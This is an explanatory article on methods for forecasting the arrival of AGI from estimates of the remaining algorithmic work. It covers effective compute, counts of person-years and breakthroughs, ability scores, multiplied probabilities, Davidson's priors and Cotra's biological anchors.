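# Forecasting AGI from estimates of the remaining algorithmic work

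## What does "remaining algorithmic work" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of skilled humans. People have tried to predict its arrival for decades; in 1988, Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to reach human level by 2010. Some forecasters poll experts, and some rely on informed intuition. Others estimate how much progress separates today's AI from AGI and divide by the estimated rate of progress. That progress comes from more computing power and from better methods of using it. "Remaining algorithmic work" is the part that better methods have to supply, and forecasters usually measure it in units of computation.

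### Training runs and training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of simple processing nodes whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, developers give the network examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems.

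Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the training compute of leading language models has since grown about 5x a year, or roughly 10,000-fold altogether. Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A 10,000-fold increase is four orders of magnitude.

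### What a better algorithm changes

An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter explains algorithmic progress with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis, each step a factor of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. With a given set of methods, more compute gives a more capable model, so the curve rises to the right. When a developer finds a better method, such as a cleaner selection of training data or a new way to encode the positions of words, the same capability takes less compute and the curve shifts to the left.

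The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines as the FLOP the old algorithm needs to reach a given performance divided by the FLOP the new one needs. If the old algorithm needs three times as much, the gain is 3x.

One can also read the shift vertically, as more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways, looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute and later models that beat an earlier one with about the same compute. In the Gradient Updates essay's example of the vertical reading, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

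The usual term, "algorithmic progress," is loose. It covers both cleverer network designs and better data, which produce shifts that look the same on the graph. Some writers prefer "software progress" for that reason.

Multiplying the efficiency gain by the compute gives the quantity on which most of these forecasts rest:

effective compute = training compute × accumulated efficiency gain since a reference year

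A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect to owning a larger fleet of chips. A figure for effective compute means little without its reference year, just as a price in constant dollars means little without its base year.

Distillation is hard to fit into this definition. A developer who distils a model trains a small "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of what the teacher can do with a fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it records an efficiency gain of thirty to forty times. Anyone starting from nothing would have to train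 BERT first, and would therefore need about 103% of BERT's training compute to get DistilBERT.

The gain from distillation also doesn't extend beyond the frontier. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but, as the essay from Epoch AI points out, it can't produce higher capabilities at 10^25 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that a method that needs an existing teacher cannot directly advance the state of the art. AGI would have to be more capable than any existing teacher, so a forecaster who includes distilled models in the data on algorithmic progress will measure a rate that partly doesn't apply to the remaining work. Excluding these models is also difficult because outsiders often can't tell which ones were distilled. According to the essay, there is some chance that even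 o3, a leading OpenAI model in its day, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

### The forecasting formula

Call the effective compute at which a model should reach the target the compute requirement. The remaining gap is the requirement divided by today's effective compute. If training compute grows by a constant factor each year, and algorithmic efficiency by another, effective compute grows by the product of the two. The question is how many such yearly multiplications close the gap, and logarithms turn that into a division:

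years left = log10(remaining gap) / (log10(yearly compute growth) + log10(yearly algorithmic growth))

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes this step as "simple division". The essay reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, the best-known forecast of this kind. It quotes later estimates of both rates, with training compute growing 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year.

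At those rates, a million-fold gap, a round number used only for illustration, would take about 5.8 years to close. The base-10 logarithm of a million is 6. The logarithms of 3.6 and 3 are 0.556 and 0.477, which add up to 1.033 orders of magnitude a year, and 6 divided by 1.033 is about 5.8.

In those 5.8 years, training compute grows about 1,700-fold, and better algorithms supply the other factor of about 590. The remaining algorithmic work in this example is therefore a 590x efficiency gain. This amount is not a fixed property of AGI, because it shrinks as training compute grows. If training compute stopped growing tomorrow, algorithms would have to supply the full factor of one million, which would take 12.6 years at 3x a year.

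Other published rates are similar, though estimates of the algorithmic part differ widely. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5x for better chips, 2.5x for larger investment and 3x for algorithms, and round the product down to 10x a year. At that rate, each order of magnitude in the gap takes about a year to close. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses about 15x a year, which would close the illustrative gap in 5.1 years.

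In a 2023 report for the AI research funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson applied the same division to a different interval, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude. At an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, the simple version of the calculation gives eight years.

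### What has to hold for the division to work

The compute requirement has to be a definite, fixed number. Davidson defines it as the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained AGI using the ideas of 2020, given two to five years to experiment with it. Nobody can run that experiment, so forecasters have to infer the requirement from something else, sometimes on weak evidence. Many have started from the computing capacity of the human brain, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, objects that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

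The growth rates also have to stay constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. In Davidson's simple version, growth slows from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year because developers cannot keep raising the share of the world's AI chips that they devote to one training run. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model puts ceilings on both spending and algorithmic gains, so growth slows as it nears them. By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI assistance is already making progress at the AI company Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. If that is right, extrapolating the older average will give a date that is too late, at least until a ceiling slows growth.

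The formula adds the two rates as if they were independent, but they may not be, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the compute available for experiments drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute growth would lower both rates. The estimate of 12.6 years without compute growth would then be too short, because algorithmic progress would fall below 3x a year.

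Finally, the formula works only if progress can be expressed as a multiplier on compute. The leftward shift in the graph is accurate only if an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, and many improvements are not. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that yields a 2x gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000x gain at 10^25. No single number in the formula can represent such an improvement, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger runs.

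A new method might also do something the old methods could not do with any amount of compute. Its efficiency gain would then be infinite, and the division would be useless for forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Cotra's report on similar grounds, because he expected a paradigm change that no rate of algorithmic progress would capture. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that no such change had yet occurred.

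A milder version of this problem already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model reasons at length before it answers. Because computation at the time of use is not training compute, a forecaster has to convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute or leave it out, and neither option is quite satisfactory.

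### Which target the date is for

The requirement in the formula depends on the target, and not all forecasters target AGI as defined above. Cotra's formal target was transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, largely avoids the term AGI and uses narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the coding milestone, and the November update by Lifland and colleagues covers the next two.

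| Target | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of skilled humans |
| Transformative AI | AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
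| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. An Automated Coder might write all of a company's software but choose experiments badly, so it would not be a Superhuman AI Researcher. Transformative AI also need not be AGI, since a system that automated scientific research might transform the economy but still fail at much of what skilled people do.

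Forecast dates therefore differ by milestone. In their November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, but they give only a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Wording alone can move a date much further, even between descriptions that sound to most readers like nearly the same event. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

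In the formula, an easier target has a smaller requirement and therefore a smaller gap. If an Automated Coder needed a hundred times less effective compute than AGI, it would arrive about two years sooner at the rates in the worked example. Treating a forecast for an Automated Coder as a forecast for AGI would then predict AGI about two years too early.

### Three ways to measure the missing part

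The growth rates at least have a historical record. The gap has none, and forecasters have gone about measuring it in quite different ways.

Some forecasts measure the remaining work in person-years of research or in major breakthroughs. AI 2027 estimated the "human-only time" between its later milestones, meaning how long the present human workforce would need to get from one to the next. It then shortened those times to allow for help from AI. Such measures do not need compute as their unit, but someone still has to judge how much work remains.

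Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI's Direct Approach measure the missing part in compute, and the formula applies directly to this measure. Cotra estimated the requirement from comparisons with biology, mainly the human brain. The Direct Approach uses scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size, its training data and its prediction error, to estimate how much compute would make a model's output hard to tell from a human expert's.

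The remaining method is to estimate how far the target lies along a trend in what AI can do. The most commonly used trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead add two more trends, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Because these trends are plotted against calendar time, extrapolating them can give a date without any reference to compute. The AI Futures Project instead picks the point on the trend that should correspond to an Automated Coder, estimates how much effective compute a model would need to reach it, and uses that amount as the compute requirement.

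## Can the work be counted in person-years, discoveries or share of the way?

The simplest way to estimate the remaining work is to treat AGI as a large programming job and ask how many person-years it would take. Alan Turing made an early estimate of this kind in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". The paper introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation.

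### Person-years

Turing guessed that a machine could play the imitation game well with about 10^9 binary digits of storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 digits, and he thought that only a small part of this served the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000), provided that "nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

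He also predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. No machine did that well by 2000. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which people chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a persona. The participants took the model for the human 73% of the time.

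An error of 25 years is modest for a forecast made in 1950, but Turing's arithmetic does little to explain why the error was so small. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or about 2.8 trillion binary digits at 16 digits per weight. Writing them by hand at a thousand digits a day would take more than seven million person-years. Nobody had to, because training sets the weights automatically. Turing partly expected this, since he remarked that a faster method than hand-programming seemed desirable and proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it.

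In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write common sense by hand in formal logic, including facts so obvious that encyclopedias leave them out. In 1986 he estimated that finishing it would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He assumed that the necessary common sense was limited and that a program with enough of it could learn the rest by reading. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc took some 2,000 person-years and $200 million and accumulated 30 million assertions, but never reached the point where it could learn the rest by reading.

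Lenat's estimate failed because he underestimated the amount of work, not because the work went slowly. He had allowed for about 700 rules per person-year, and the project averaged about 15,000 assertions per person-year. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since many assertions are simpler than the rules he had in mind. Still, the staff wrote over a hundred times as many entries as he had thought necessary without coming close to finishing. Person-years suit jobs that resemble ones already finished, and neither Turing nor Lenat had such a job to compare with. The "human-only times" in AI 2027 have the same weakness, although they cover shorter stretches of work.

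### Counting discoveries

If the missing work is mostly insight, a count of discoveries may measure it better than hours of labor. Early researchers tended to think that few discoveries were needed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set up Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1960s with the goal of building a working AI within a decade, according to The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011). Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Part of the optimism may have come from chess. Open Philanthropy (2016) describes a belief among young researchers that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but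 could do almost nothing else.

By the early 1970s McCarthy put the wait at between five and five hundred years. He thought nobody had yet identified the main problems and that solving them would take at least one major stroke of genius. Later he expressed the requirement in scientists and Manhattan Projects. Newser's *John McCarthy, Who Coined Term Artificial Intelligence, Dead at 84* gives it as "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project." Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates another version to 1978, with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The decimals are a joke, but a government can schedule only the funding, because nobody can arrange when an Einstein will appear.

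Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) forecast AGI from a sequence of discoveries. Solomonoff expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving programs and programs that understand English five to ten years later, between 1991 and 2045. Later milestones put AGI between 2022 and 2076. That range is 54 years wide, and 49 of those years are due to the first milestone, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from a single discovery with no known schedule. The order also turned out to be wrong, because language models learned to understand English before anyone had found a general theory of problem solving.

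At the start of 2025 the software engineer Steve Newman framed the time to AGI as the number of breakthroughs still needed divided by the number that arrive each year. His *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. He counts one major breakthrough in the roughly 22 months between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3: reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning that models had generated themselves. He thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs and will therefore take at least twice that long. Reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough of that scale each year. In his slow scenario, breakthroughs come only every few years, and AI still hasn't drastically changed the world by 2035.

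If AGI needs three more discoveries, a number chosen only for illustration, they would take 5.5 years on average at a rate of one every 22 months. If they arrive at random, the standard deviation is 22 months times the square root of three, or about 3.2 years. Even someone who knew both of Newman's numbers exactly could not predict closely when AGI will arrive.

Nobody knows how many breakthroughs AGI still needs or how often they occur, and Newman concedes that he has not defined "breakthrough". A looser definition gives seven in the ten years to 2024, from the skip connections that made very deep networks trainable to the first reasoning models. At that rate, three more would take a little over four years. But the looser definition has to apply to future advances too, so AGI might need ten, which would take about 14 years.

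In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates the wait for the next big discovery using only the date of the last one. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. In the usual form of the rule, the chance that it lasts more than x further years is t / (t + x). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for something equally important is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that it comes sooner is 25%. For a shift as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years.

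Alexander argues successfully against the view that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The argument is weaker as a forecast of AGI, because the next big discovery may be the wrong one, or only one of several that AGI needs.

The number of breakthroughs left could also be zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky has guessed that superintelligence needs "zero to two" more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". If he is right, the remaining work is larger training runs and ordinary improvements, and counting breakthroughs can't give a date for AGI.

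### Which abilities are still missing?

Some researchers have tried to name the missing pieces. In a January 2025 interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis listed reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory. He also called the models inconsistent, very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which is more sceptical, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its author thinks language models have made no progress on any of the six. Newman also had candidates, such as memory and continuous learning, but in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) he admitted that he knew something was missing but didn't really know what.

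OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has made parts of these lists out of date, most clearly on reasoning. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release.

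The best evidence on generalization comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Leading models had been scoring about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This result is hard to reconcile with "no progress". It is also progress on one kind of data efficiency, learning a new task from little experience. The test doesn't measure the other kind, learning from little training data, because Astra had already been pre-trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

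Better software solved much of the memory problem within a single task, without a discovery of the kind Newman counts. When the software around the model preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The problem remains between tasks, so continual learning, which was on the 2025 lists, still belongs there. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that what Astra learns "dies with the run". *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Astra invents its own notation for an unfamiliar environment and then discards it.

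Planning and reliability also remain problems, though the failures now come later in the work. Astra can work alone for days on tasks that span several occupations, but according to Huxiu, the length of task it can complete falls from 12 hours at a 50% success rate to 70 minutes at 80%. Huxiu also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. R&D World reports that in six-day research runs, AI agents reviewed the literature and ran experiments capably but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback. Astra also still makes things up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again.

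Learning from video may never have belonged on the list. OpenAI abandoned video generation in 2026 to concentrate on text models, which suggests it doesn't consider video essential, although generating video and learning from it are different problems.

The number of items on such a list is not a reliable count of the discoveries needed. One discovery might remove several items. For example, a good method of continual learning might also improve planning and reliability. Other items may need only more training or better surrounding software, and new ones may appear once models attempt longer tasks.

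### Share of the way

A forecaster can also estimate what share of the distance to AGI has been covered, without counting individual pieces of work. If that share is s and grows by r each year, AGI is (1 − s) / r years away.

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began informally asking experienced AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Typical answers were 5 to 10%, and most of the researchers had noticed no acceleration. At those rates, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

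Asking people about their own subfield was sensible, because they know it best. The weak point was the assumption that the pace would hold. In automated mathematics, the work that remained in 2012 did not take centuries, whatever share had been done by then. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it.

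*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in place of an expert's impression. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of ability tests. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

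| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. If scores kept rising at that pace, the missing 43 points would take another 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

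This date looks much less reliable when the rows are considered individually. Of the 43 missing points, 23 belong to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, on which GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4. The pace for those three is zero, so extrapolating it gives no date. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks and can gain no more. Converting a share into a date requires knowing the pace of progress on the work that remains.

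The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total to zero. A score that can fall from 57% to 0% under another reasonable formula is a poor measure of the distance to AGI, though neither objection shows which average is right.

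As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not posted a score for any later model on the definition's official page. Astra would presumably score higher on reasoning, but its memory storage score would probably still be low if Forrester and Huxiu are right about what it forgets. Even a full score would not show that a model has physical skills, which the framework excludes, and its designers do not offer it as a predictor of automation.

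Impressions of the share, made without a test, have changed even faster. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Brockman described himself in April 2026 as "basically 70 to 80% there". In September, after Astra's release, he said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that he named no definition or test. Forrester also declared in September that AGI had arrived. It used its own 2025 definition, which makes any share of the way look large because the first of its four stages requires only competence in a specific domain under close supervision.

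### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to list everything that has to happen by a given year, estimate the odds of each step and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Their target, transformative AGI, is more demanding than AGI because it requires AI to do most human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043.

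They put the probability of inventing the necessary algorithms at 60%, of finding a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans at 40%, of getting running costs below $25 an hour at 16%, of having cheap and capable robots at 60%, and of massively expanding chip and power production at 46%. The other five steps are avoiding delays caused by regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depressions (95%).

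0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The result is 0.4%, and the remaining algorithmic work has surprisingly little effect on it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain their 60% estimate for that work with the words "Hard to say", but replacing it with certainty would raise the result only to about 0.7%. For AGI in the purely cognitive sense, the robots and most of the industrial expansion are not required. The first two steps alone have a joint probability of 24%.

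The usual objection is that the steps are not independent. AI good enough to pass the first step would help engineers with robots and chips, and if the algorithms came early, more years would remain for everything else. Multiplication is valid for dependent steps, but only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities do. They assume, for example, that a world on track to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, and they think such a world would face a higher risk of war and regulation. They concede that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low, and they invite readers to substitute their own estimates.

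The reply answers the charge of a simple mistake, but it leaves open whether the forecast's conditional odds were raised enough. If the four technical steps after the algorithms each had an 80% chance, the product would be about 9%, over twenty times the forecast's figure. People find it hard to judge how likely an event is while assuming that several unlikely ones have already happened, and this forecast depends mostly on four such judgements.

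### Forecasting without an estimate of the gap

Because people have estimated the remaining work so badly, one might try to forecast AGI without such an estimate. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

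Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that could have produced AGI. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success one would have given to the very first year. After n failed trials, and with his preferred setting for how quickly failures count, the rule is:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

One can think of the rule as starting with 1/p imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. Every real failure adds one to the number of trials and nothing to the successes, so the chance slowly falls. To cover the next m trials, one multiplies together the chances that each of them fails. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

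chance of no success in the next m trials = (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + 1/p + m − 1)

The choice of p, the chance of AGI in the first year of research, matters most. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for predicting an event whose causes are unknown, sets p at 1/2. Under this rule, after 64 failed years from 1956, the chance of failure in all of the next 16 is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejects this version because of the 50% chance it gives to the first year.

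He derives a lower p, between 1/1000 and 1/100, from comparisons with, for instance, ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failure in all 16 years is 363/379, or 95.8%, which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The ends of his range give about 1.5% and 9%.

Sixty-four years without AGI hardly affect this result, since they lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 4% must therefore have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

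Davidson also tries other definitions of a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. After weighting the different versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

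The method avoids Lenat's kind of mistake by ignoring almost everything that has happened in AI. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years. The calendar-year version with p = 1/300 then gives about a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. That is down from 4%, even though AI has learned in the meantime to write software and prove theorems, because the rule counts those years only as failures. Davidson offers the result as a prior for forecasters to revise with other evidence, and by 2026 that evidence is far too strong to leave out.

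## How much training compute would AGI need with known algorithms?

Nobody can list the discoveries that AGI still needs, but a forecaster can put the question another way. If algorithms never improved again, how much training compute would AGI take? The answer is a number of FLOP, possibly an absurdly large one, and every later improvement counts as a discount on it:

training compute needed in year t = compute needed with today's algorithms / efficiency gain between today and year t

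The unknown research can be treated as a number that divides the compute AGI would need with known algorithms. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander illustrates this with the board game Go. A computer could in principle play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, but this would take vastly more compute than exists. A good Go program therefore uses less compute to do something that was already possible, and perhaps AGI will too.

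### Brain-sized computers

The first forecasts of this kind ignored training. They estimated the computing speed of the human brain, then extrapolated computer prices to predict when an equally fast machine would be affordable. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, trace the approach to work by the statistician I. J. Good in 1966. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Ten years later he had raised this to 10^14 and expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by 2029. By 2009 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the next year, was predicting it for around 2028.

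Ajeya Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that such forecasts expected AGI too soon because they left out the compute needed to find the right program. A computer fast enough to run a brain is useless without that program. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look better in 2026 than they did when Cotra said this, but she was right that the argument left out this compute.

### The six anchors

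Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to find the program. "TAI" is transformative AI, and her target was a single trained model that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people ran many copies of it. She compared the compute needed to train such a model with six quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

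Most of the anchors depend on how much computation the brain does per second. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each fires about once a second. If one firing counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra took this figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so this internal computation would dominate only if each neuron needed more than a thousand times as many FLOP as each synapse.

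Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation. She reasoned that human designs tend to be about a hundred times less efficient than nature's, but that the model would not have to do everything a brain does, which reduces the requirement by a factor of ten. The result is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

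That is the cost of running the model. For the cost of training it, three of the six anchors, the neural network anchors, extrapolate from existing models. A network of this size would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, and larger networks need more training data:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of weights. K is a constant, and K × P^0.8 is the number of data points. H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first.

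Cotra works through a small example, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 weights and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour, and K = 1,700:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At an optimistic 2020 price this would have cost $200 million, which may be why nobody had done it.

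The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the standard training method was far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still less useful than a person in almost any job. Natural selection produced human learning ability with feedback only once a generation, so training a model to learn that well might take horizons of months or years. But developers can reward a model for each good step without waiting for the final result and break long decisions into short pieces of reasoning, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

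Training compute depends heavily on how much learning carries over from short tasks to long ones. Suppose a share q of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years if q is 0.2, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case. Cotra had no measurement of q, so she split the range of horizons into three: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years).

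The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. That is about 10^9 seconds at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because AI models need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years.

The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra treats the typical ancestor as similar to a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 of them alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

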